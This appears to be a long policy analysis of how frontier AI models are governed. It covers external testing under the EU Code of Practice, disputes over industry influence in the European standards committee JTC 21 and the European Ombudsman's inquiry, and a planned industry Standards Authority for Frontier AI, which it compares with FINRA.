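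In the Forum's version, the developer decides whether and when to bring in outsiders. The report is most useful on what a good assessor should look for. For example, an assessor reviewing a cyber test should ask whether it measures real offensive ability or only skill at solving puzzles. An assessor reading a company's whole safety argument should notice if it assumes a model is safe because no evidence of danger has been found.

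The Code made external testing a requirement rather than an option. According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, the first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The final version, quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". It no longer names the AI Office as a possible tester, and it makes exceptions, for instance for developers who cannot find a suitable evaluator.

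The Code also adds rights for the evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the access they should get, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Forum had said only that a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". The developer must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings influenced its decision to release the model. It must also publish its criteria for selecting researchers to test the model after release, and normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

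The Code left out some of the Forum's detail. The Code's main duty is to have outsiders evaluate the model, and a developer could probably fulfil it without letting anyone review the design of its own tests or the reasoning in its safety argument. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomed the duty but asked for more detailed guidance in future versions and robust legal protection for evaluators.

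A standard would have to replace "adequately qualified" and "independent" with something an auditor can check. With invented numbers, a clause might read:

> Before release, the provider shall have at least two external assessors test the model for each risk in Annex A. Each assessor shall meet the competence criteria in Annex B and shall receive no more than 10% of its annual income from the provider. The provider shall give the assessors the model version with the fewest safeguards for at least 20 working days. The assessors shall send their methods, results and any limits on their access to the provider and the AI Office at the same time.

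An auditor could verify most of this from contracts, accounts and access logs. The provider could no longer choose a friendly assessor that gets most of its income from the provider, give that assessor three days with a heavily guarded model and pass on a favourable summary.

The clause would also create new difficulties. If all six Forum members hired the same assessor and each paid the maximum, they would provide 60% of its income, and the rest would have to come from smaller developers, governments or donors. Few such assessors exist today. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standardised external audits of companies' compliance with their frameworks, so Annex B's drafters would have little to copy. If the committee kept the Code's exception for developers who find no qualified assessor, a demanding Annex B would make the exception easier to use. Without the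 exception, a shortage of assessors could delay harmless models.

A bigger problem is that the AI Act does not require external assessment, as The Decoder noted about the first draft. A harmonised standard is not supposed to reinterpret the law, so the Commission might refuse to cite a clause that makes outside assessors compulsory. The committee could then let the provider use a sufficiently independent internal team instead. But the Forum's report already allows that for open-ended testing, so the practice would come out of the procedure without the main thing the Code had added.

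### Standardising now or waiting

If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286, the standard would be cited around June 2030. ISO reviews its standards every 5 years, and IEC reviews its own every 3 to 12 years. A committee that named particular tests would therefore be choosing them for models that do not exist yet. If a committee had chosen MMLU when that test still separated good models from weak ones, companies might now be reporting near-perfect scores that are useless to an assessor. Companies would also have a reason to keep investing in the official test after better ones appeared.

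Waiting also has disadvantages. Without a standard, the AI Office has to judge each company's methods largely from what the company sends it. Meanwhile, the companies build their tools, contracts and training around their own practices. When the committee starts work, its members will hear that any other approach would be disruptive, which may be true by then.

Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, using the fairness of language models as a case study. The interviewees valued the formal bodies' reputation and established processes but doubted that these bodies could keep up with the technology. Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the formal bodies should handle well-established "trailing-edge" issues, and that newer, more agile institutions should write the detailed specifications for "leading-edge" ones. Fairness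 is harder to standardise than most issues in one way, because people disagree about what a fair answer is, while nobody wants a model to help with a pathogen. But keeping up with the technology is at least as serious a problem for dangerous capabilities.

The proposal does not specify who the agile partner would be. Roberts and Ziosi observe that documents from groups such as the Forum, MLCommons and the government safety institutes often work much like formal standards. If JTC 21 wrote the general requirements and the Forum wrote the tests, the companies would decide what a model had to do to pass, while the national bodies would vote only on the general requirements, the easy part. A government institute would be a better partner for anything that affects test results, with the companies as advisers.

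One response to the timing problem is a process standard, which sets out how a company should manage risk but leaves the test methods open. Its known weakness is that a company with a lax threshold can pass. The comparison studies suggest that the standard could reduce this weakness by requiring a company to define risk, explain each threshold, estimate likelihood and severity from its test results, and analyse the differences whenever it relies on an older model. An assessor could then reject a threshold if the company had given no serious reason for it, even without knowing what the right one would be. These requirements would still apply when a benchmark became outdated, and a committee could start on them now.

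The committee could also revise the standard faster by keeping the stable requirements in the main standard and putting the test methods in a separate document that it reviews every year. But the presumption of conformity comes from the Commission's citation, so the Commission would have to assess each new version of any document that carries the presumption. Quick revisions also give small firms and consumer groups less time to read a draft and object, while a frontier developer can assign someone to the work full-time.

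The annual document could avoid some of this by listing acceptable tests without giving them legal effect. A company that used a newer test would then have to explain to the assessor why it was at least as good. The pass mark should stay out of that document. Better benchmarks do not make it clearer how much danger people accept in exchange for a useful model, so unfinished science is no reason to postpone setting the pass mark or to leave it to the people who run the tests.

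## Who writes European AI standards, and the dispute over industry influence

If the EU ever puts a pass mark for frontier models into a standard, a committee like JTC 21 will draft it, with company employees among its members. Campaigners argue that large technology companies already have too much influence over JTC 21. The Commission replies that the committee needs the companies' knowledge. The dispute so far concerns standards for high-risk systems, but much the same people would probably write a standard for frontier models, under much the same rules.

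### When participation becomes capture

Regulatory capture occurs when the people who make rules for an industry come to serve that industry instead of the public. It can happen without bribery if rule-makers depend on the companies for information, hope to work for them later, or hear from nobody else for months.

From outside, ordinary expert participation can look like industry capture, because a list of the people present would be the same in both cases. Suppose an engineer from an AI company tells a working group that a proposed test takes six weeks. If that is true, and the group finds a faster test that detects the same failures, the engineer has improved the standard. If the test really takes two weeks, and the group drops it because nobody else in the room has run one, the company has captured that clause.

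A headcount shows who had the opportunity to influence a standard. To prove capture, critics would also have to show whose proposals got into the text and that those proposals left the public less protected. Such evidence is scarce because JTC 21's drafts and minutes are confidential.

### The campaigners' count

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its experts, and its secretariat did not answer a request for one. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group's researchers therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". They included people whom others on the site clearly described as involved, and found a few more through sources such as conference profiles. They also interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards. The search produced 143 names:

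| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Kroet (2025), in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, reported this figure to a wider public, but most of the 55% did not come from Big Tech. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, such as Philips. Nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, worked for American corporations, which is about as many as represented civil society.

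Corporate Europe Observatory found four current employees of Microsoft on JTC 21, four of IBM, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, as well as four people from Huawei. At least three of the Frontier Model Forum's six members therefore had staff on the committee. The study names nobody there from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, although Meta belongs to the British national committee on AI.

The campaigners acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that they could not confirm every person's membership. The Commission told them that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. The count may overstate the consultants' share, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a commercial reason to advertise their seat on the committee, while civil servants do not. The campaigners, however, saw no reason to think that some groups report their membership online more often than others.

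The figures for the national committees, which decide how each country's standards body votes, are more reliable because a few of these bodies publish lists of their members. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch AI committee and more than half of those on the French one, where civil society held 4%. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, though Britain probably has no say in adopting the standards that the Commission requests.

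The strongest evidence about Big Tech comes from the interviews. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, so its employees may sit in one European working group as experts from different countries. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described something similar. This tactic could be effective in a group that works by consensus, because the chair would mistake one company's position for broad support.

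Microsoft employees also regularly led at least three national delegations, though a delegation leader has to present the position agreed by the national committee. JTC 21 held its February 2024 plenary meeting in Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. European Commission officials pointed out in their *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that the host country's standards body chooses the venue and that a university hosted the meeting in Bath. Meeting in a company's office is weak evidence of industry capture, but it would be easy to avoid.

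### A survey with the opposite result

In the same response, dated 8 January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and said it considered this natural for highly technical documents. Thirteen months later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

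The new figure came from a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness launched on 14 March 2025. The group asked experts about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. The results are on an internal platform that only participants and some officials can open. The Commission's reply did not mention the number of responses or the share of each group.

The two counts could both be accurate, and the difference most likely comes from how they treat consultants. The campaigners counted all 24 consultants as business, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire might well choose "independent". In the campaigners' sample, 65 of the 143 people worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all 65 count as non-industry, only seven consultants would have to call themselves independent to create a non-industry majority of 72. If all 24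 did, the majority would be 62%.

The consultants on the committee are hard to classify. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on it, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports suspicions that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. Another consultant may be a retired engineer with no client in the matter. Since consultants do not have to disclose publicly whom they represent, outsiders cannot tell which of them are speaking for a client.

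A low or uneven response rate could also have changed the result. People who care about inclusiveness are probably more willing to answer questions about it. Suppose 110 of 200 experts work for companies or consultancies. If 40% of them and 60% of the other 90 answer the questionnaire, 44 replies will come from business and 54 from elsewhere. Non-industry experts would then make up 55% of respondents but only 45% of the committee. The membership may also have changed between the two counts.

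Both counts also give the same weight to an expert who writes half a standard and one who never attends. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and "maximum five" actually wrote the standards. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a project often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame". A Forum member could do the same with its own framework if JTC 21 started work on frontier models.

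To save time, CEN and CENELEC entrusted the six most delayed drafts to small groups of already active experts in October 2025, which probably concentrated the writing among even fewer people. According to ETUC, JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan that took members' concerns into account.

It would be more useful to count how many proposals for each standard came from companies, consultants, academics and civil society, and how many from each the working group accepted. JTC 21 could probably do this without publishing any drafts.

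### A contest that Big Tech lost

The best-documented dispute is over ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. An expert active in both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies had pushed hard to use the standard for Article 17. A Microsoft employee who had edited the standard internationally was also JTC 21's editor for that item. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

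These companies do not control JTC 21, since the committee wrote EN 18286 instead of adopting the international text they favoured. SBS, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible, and according to ETUC, the group agreed unanimously on the draft in October 2025. The Commission's opposition to the international text was probably decisive. Its scrutiny worked as a safeguard because the two texts defined risk in visibly different ways, but officials might not notice a test that is slightly too easy to pass.

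International texts still influence JTC 21's other work. CEN and CENELEC judged more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 to be highly similar to ISO/IEC ones. Six of the seven ISO/IEC standards with a named editor had an editor from a company. Editors cannot impose a text, but keeping existing wording is easier than getting a whole group to agree on something new. JTC 21's chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants preferred standards "that focus on best practice rather than enforceable requirements". Such standards would suit companies that want to keep their discretion.

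### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

In May 2025 the campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of the working group on risk and quality management. The Commission replied in August that it held no such documents. By then, on 16 July, the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside the Ombudsman's remit, so the complaint concerned the Commission's supervision of them. The group made four demands:

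- The Commission should publish the affiliations of the experts who draft harmonised standards.
- It should ensure that consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent.
- The public should have access to minutes and working documents.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests on the committees.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. In the opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho asked 13 questions about supervision, transparency and the balance of interests, and asked to inspect the Commission's interim reviews of the drafts and a list of the experts and their employers. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was "not responsible" for what CEN and CENELEC produced or how. Anjinho thought this was difficult to reconcile with the case law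 that obliges the Commission to monitor the two bodies' work in detail.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted this duty but maintained that the drafting itself was up to CEN and CENELEC. It noted that they must report on their work every six months, including how they have helped small firms and societal groups take part.

The campaigners had also proposed rules similar to those for the expert groups that advise the European Commission on policy, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. It added that someone would first have to assess how publishing the committees' membership and documents would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

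The first objection is correct but applies only to the strictest version of the proposal, since a rule can require experts to name their employer or client without excluding any of them. The second is partly convincing for drafts, because the national bodies sell the finished standards, but much less convincing for a list of employers, because nobody would buy one.

The existing confidentiality rule may also be narrower than many people think. The full sentence in the code of conduct, which the European Commission quotes, forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation only if they do so without consent and while using information that is not in the official minutes. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes the ban without these conditions. Under the full wording, experts apparently may say who sits on the committee, as long as they do not attribute unrecorded remarks to anyone.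 But one participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules forbade even discussing who was on the committee. CEN and CENELEC could clarify the rule with a short notice.

On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote to the Commission again. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho acknowledged that the Commission's reply had clarified the monitoring and the efforts at inclusiveness, but considered transparency unresolved. The Commission had read *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly, but Anjinho noted that the Court had not taken a position on minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of requiring more openness.

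The decision followed on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho also made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

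Those suggestions are not binding. The decision clears the Commission of failing in its own duties, but leaves open whether large companies have too much influence in JTC 21. The Commission could probably best address that question through the standardisation request. The six-monthly reports required under the request already have to cover participation, so a future request could also ask for the number of experts by type of employer and the clients that consultants represent. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but their EU funding and the legal status of harmonised standards would give them good reasons to negotiate.

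### Support for the under-represented groups

Regulation 1025/2012 provides for four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers in European standardisation. They have no vote, but the EU pays for much of their work. The European Commission gave these average annual grants, which cover all their activities in standardisation, of which AI is a small part:

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant | Role in JTC 21 |
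|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Follows the work without much technical discussion |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

These organisations have some influence. SBS leads the group that drafts several of the most important standards, and ANEC has developed a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights. Smaller organisations such as 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit also take part. The Commission funds individual experts through the StandICT.eu programme and has offered grants to recruit people from academia, civil society and small firms.

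According to the Commission's 2025 evaluation of the regulation, EU funding mostly offsets the four organisations' costs. But those costs are for their current work, which may be less than they need to do. ETUC's grant might pay for three or four people, who have to follow standards in every field that affects workers. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending the meetings and consolidating the feedback was already "a full-time job". A large company can send a specialist to each working group and another to each national committee.

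SBS and ETUC also started the task group on inclusiveness, which dates from January 2023 and meets monthly. Its public newsletter has about 500 subscribers and is one of the best sources on JTC 21's progress. After the 2025 questionnaire, the task group proposed several measures to make the process more inclusive. The proposals are on the same internal platform as the questionnaire results, so the people the measures are meant to bring in cannot read them.

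The Commission's observers and the right of formal objection are two further checks. But the observers do not represent consumers or workers, and a consumer organisation that thinks a cited standard is too weak would have to persuade a member state or the European Parliament to object.

According to the European Commission's summary, the evaluation found that the four organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process, how the standards bodies are run, and a lack of awareness and skills. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call a lack of awareness and knowledge one of the biggest barriers and support better teaching about standards at universities. Better teaching would help, but it would not give anyone a vote or pay for travel. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

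International committees are even harder to join. Dornier pointed out that ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the four organisations, and that taking part there as well would require twice the resources. When JTC 21 starts from an ISO/IEC text, consumer and worker representatives may therefore see it only after companies have negotiated most of the wording.

### Should private bodies decide questions of fundamental rights?

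Some critics would object even if JTC 21 were perfectly balanced, because private organisations would still be making decisions about people's rights. They point out that the AI Act requires the remaining risk to fundamental rights to be acceptable and training data to be sufficiently representative, but gives no figures for either, so the standards have to settle both. Two French academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory observed that the Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The European Commission agreed that this "might appear as a new challenge".

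On this argument, such choices are political because people with the same facts can reasonably make different ones. Suppose recruitment software recommends 30% of male applicants and 21% of equally qualified women. A statistician can calculate the ratio, 0.7, and say how certain it is, but cannot say whether it is acceptable. In 1978 American federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Engineers could have proposed the same threshold, but public authorities chose it and had to defend it.

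The critics also argue that standards bodies are the wrong institutions to make these choices. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a discussion paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) writes that these bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. The European Commission answers that its request required CEN and CENELEC to gather such expertise, and that many more specialists in fundamental rights work on the AI standards than on those for other product safety laws. This is a good answer on expertise but a weaker one on legitimacy, because voters can remove a legislator who sets a bad limit but not a member of a working group.

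The argument also needs a fourth premise, that nobody with democratic legitimacy corrects the result. The Commission disputes this premise most convincingly, citing its own assessment and the right of formal objection. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that the assessment can make a difference. But officials check the standard against the law, which gives them little to check against where it says only "acceptable".

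The critics are right that a private committee should not have the last word on how much discrimination is acceptable, but standards can still address the subject. Giorgi, who strongly opposes leaving decisions about rights to private organisations, accepts that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complicated. The committee could define how to measure the difference between groups, which data to use and how large the sample must be. The Commission or the legislators could then set the limit after a public debate.

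JTC 21 could also avoid the question by prescribing only a process, such as steps for detecting and reducing bias. Hallensleben conceded that this tends to make it harder to enforce an outcome. Shrishak warned that a company could complete every step and its system could still cause harm. In practice, the company would then decide how much bias to accept, and a process standard for frontier models has the same weakness.

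### The proposed new standardisation regulation

The Ombudsman made those suggestions seven weeks after the Commission proposed replacing Regulation 1025/2012. The Commission mainly wants to speed up standard-setting. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission lists delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market. When it opened a consultation on the reform in September 2025, the European Commission (2025) promised a faster, more responsive process and stressed European competitiveness.

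The EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026) summarises a March 2026 hearing where speakers discussed how to include more stakeholders in standardisation and how to speed up the work. The EESC is an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and civil society. According to Adach, the October 2026 proposal contains new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, along with a Chief Standardisation Officer and a Centre of Excellence on European Standardisation.

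Small firms are supposed to be among the reform's main beneficiaries, but their associations are not satisfied. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, responded two days after the proposal with a statement in EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). It warned that the reform could reduce small firms' role to supporting EU legislation, although companies also use standards for other purposes, such as making products that work together. SMEunited was also one of the three associations behind the December paper from SBS.

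A faster process could help these groups or hurt them, depending on where the Commission saves time. Cutting the average project from six years to four would make it easier for an organisation with three or four specialists to see one through. Shorter consultations would hurt these groups, because they need time to read a draft and find someone who understands it. EN 18286 shows that the EU can save time elsewhere. Nearly nine months passed between the end of its twelve-week enquiry and the citation, including three months after CEN and CENELEC had adopted the standard.

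The plan to let other standards developers contribute could bring in useful specifications more quickly but also give companies a new way to influence European standards. If a consortium of companies wrote a text and a recognised body adopted it with few changes, the public might never learn who had drafted it. The AI Alliance, which develops most of its projects in public, would probably meet strict openness conditions more easily than the Frontier Model Forum would.

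The European Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal. They could require everyone who helps draft a harmonised standard, whether in JTC 21 or in an outside body, to disclose their employer and any client they represent. The Commission would then no longer have to persuade CEN and CENELEC to publish this information.

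## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the case for self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three founders of the Frontier Model Forum, are planning a standards body that would not answer to any government. They intend it to be a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The EU, meanwhile, is debating how much outside developers may contribute to its standards.

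### How the plan lost its government supervisor

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whose *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026) called for an American standards body under federal oversight, funded mostly by the industry. The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its weights were open. Weaker models, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

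At first, developers would volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. The body would develop its early tests with the companies, but would later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

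The companies had a practical reason to welcome a fixed procedure, because a 30-day test is easier to plan for than a sudden order. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable its two strongest models, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI then agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

For a few weeks the government seemed interested. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises American financial markets. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan,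 2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of reporting by the American news site The Information. The companies therefore turned to a purely private body only after the plan for a supervised one had stalled.

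### What the companies have confirmed

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added many details, but they came from unnamed people familiar with the matter:

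| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| The three companies are working on a standards body | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| The idea comes from Hassabis's proposal and its model, FINRA | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Provisional name: Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) | Unnamed sources |
| Launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 | Unnamed sources |
| No government oversight | Unnamed sources |
| Rules on testing, incident reports and auditors | Unnamed sources |
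| Membership rules, enforcement powers | Apparently undecided or undisclosed |

The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself. CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards, already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources for the more complex tests that frontier models need.

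The group was also considering candidates for the top posts, though it had not yet approached all of them. The candidates included Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Trump and Biden White Houses on technology, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a candidate for scientific adviser. Such leaders would give the authority some independence from the companies, but only if the companies could not easily dismiss them.

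### The Frontier Model Forum's place

The planned authority would have much the same founders as the Forum, which already publishes best practices for its six members. The main difference is that the Forum describes methods and lets each member choose among them, while the authority would set rules that auditors could check. It might also decide who is qualified to be an auditor.

None of the reports gives the Forum a role in the authority. The authority could still use the Forum's technical reports as a starting point, but there is good reason to keep the Forum's information exchange separate. The Forum argues that companies stop sharing when they fear a penalty, and a member would probably hesitate to report its own failed safeguard to a body that could discipline it.

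The authority would also begin with fewer companies. The reports do not name Microsoft or Amazon as founders, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's proposal. The first round of assessments would probably not cover Meta. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that a new organisation might not solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating one.

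### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, which buy and sell shares for customers. By law, a brokerage that deals with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A firm that FINRA expels therefore generally loses the right to deal with the public.

FINRA writes detailed rules, for instance on what a broker must find out about a customer before recommending an investment. It examines each firm every few years, and riskier ones more often. It can demand documents and testimony, and refusing to cooperate can end a broker's career. It can fine, suspend or expel a member for violations. Its largest penalty so far, about $70 million in 2021, was against the trading app Robinhood, partly for giving customers misleading information.

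The SEC supervises all of this under the Securities Exchange Act. FINRA must file its proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and has to approve most of them before they take effect. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can change its rules. A firm can appeal a penalty to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought a private body probably cannot use such power on its own.

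Even with a supervisor, FINRA has many critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large brokerages find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. A few years ago FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that it restricted no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises law firms in investment disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault with brokers, but it based the count on public records.

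### Comparing the authority with FINRA

| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Required by law | No legal duty |
| Supervisor | SEC | None in the reported plan |
| Access to evidence | Can demand documents and testimony | Not known |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not known |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority in Hassabis's proposal |
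| Money | Fees under rules filed with the SEC | Mostly from industry in Hassabis's proposal |

The first two rows matter most because the others largely depend on them. If the authority fined Anthropic or told it to delay a model, Anthropic could refuse, leave and keep selling the model, since no law would require it to be a member. Its reputation would suffer and some customers might object, but a brokerage that did the same would have to close. The SEC cannot fill the gap under its present powers because the Securities Exchange Act covers securities trading, not AI models, so Congress would probably have to pass a law.

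The number of members also matters. FINRA has thousands of other members to pay its bills if one leaves, but if three companies funded the authority equally, it would lose a third of its income when one left. It would therefore have a strong reason to avoid offending any of them. A long-term contract could help, for example by obliging each company to pay for five years even if it withdrew.

FINRA mostly checks how firms behave, and it can compare a broker's records with a rule, whereas the authority would have to judge whether a new product is safe before anyone uses it. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, is a better comparison in this respect because it approves aircraft designs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an agency like the FAA that could block unsafe models.

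Aircraft inspectors, however, can rely on decades of agreed tests. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by three former officials and policy specialists, points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate soon loses its value if the developer keeps changing the system. It also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, a danger FINRA has never faced, and that some of its findings would themselves be national security secrets.

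FINRA is therefore a reasonable model for the industry-funded, government-backed body that Hassabis proposed in July. It fits the reported plan poorly, because that plan includes industry funding but not compulsory membership or a government overseer equivalent to the SEC. Without those, the authority would be closer to a trade association with an inspection programme.

### The argument for self-regulation

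Supporters of self-regulation argue that AI companies should write and enforce their own rules because the companies have the expertise and money to do so, can act quickly, and want to avoid a disaster as much as anyone.

The claim about expertise is mostly true. The Council on Foreign Relations agrees that the people who can properly test frontier models increasingly work for private companies. But a regulator can hire such people or take their evidence without letting their employers decide what counts as safe. The working group's own list of candidates includes some leading experts, such as Barnes, who work outside the companies.

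Speed is a stronger argument for self-regulation. Hassabis suggested updating the tests every three months, while the European standard EN 18286 took nearly three and a half years. But quick rules help only if companies follow them, and a voluntary body can move only as fast as its slowest important member. Hassabis wanted the body to be running by the end of 2026, but the three companies had apparently not launched it by early December, even though they didn't have to wait for legislation. Frequent changes to the tests would also give outsiders little time to object.

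Few governments can match the salaries that AI companies offer, and large-scale tests need expensive computing, so Hassabis argues that most of the money will have to come from industry. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid the agencies that rated their products and the agencies gave top grades to many bad ones. It proposes that only money from outside the industry should pay for defining "safe", while the companies could fund shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. The companies would then still bear much of the expense without paying the people who set the pass mark.

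The last premise, that the companies share an interest in avoiding disaster, is the most important and the hardest to judge. One company's accident can lead to restrictions on all of them, so each has a reason to care how careful its rivals are. But a company has less interest in preventing a disaster than society does if it would bear only part of the damage. Suppose an extra month of testing costs a company $500 million in lost sales and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit to society is $1 billion, so the testing is worthwhile. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected benefit is $100 million, and it has a financial reason to skip the testing.

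A common rule could change this calculation. If every competitor also waited a month, fewer customers would switch and the company might lose only $80 million, which would make waiting worthwhile. The best argument for the authority is that companies that want to be careful might need a shared rule to do so. But the rule works only if the others obey. A company that secretly skipped the wait would win customers from its rivals, and developers outside the authority, including the Chinese ones, could skip it openly. The authority would need inspections and penalties for its members, and a law to reach anyone else.

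Greater liability would also help, since a company would then bear more than a tenth of the damage. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued for legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The American nuclear industry's experience offers some support for self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. They knew that another accident anywhere could close every plant. The institute is generally considered a success, but it has always had the backing of a government regulator that could shut down a plant.

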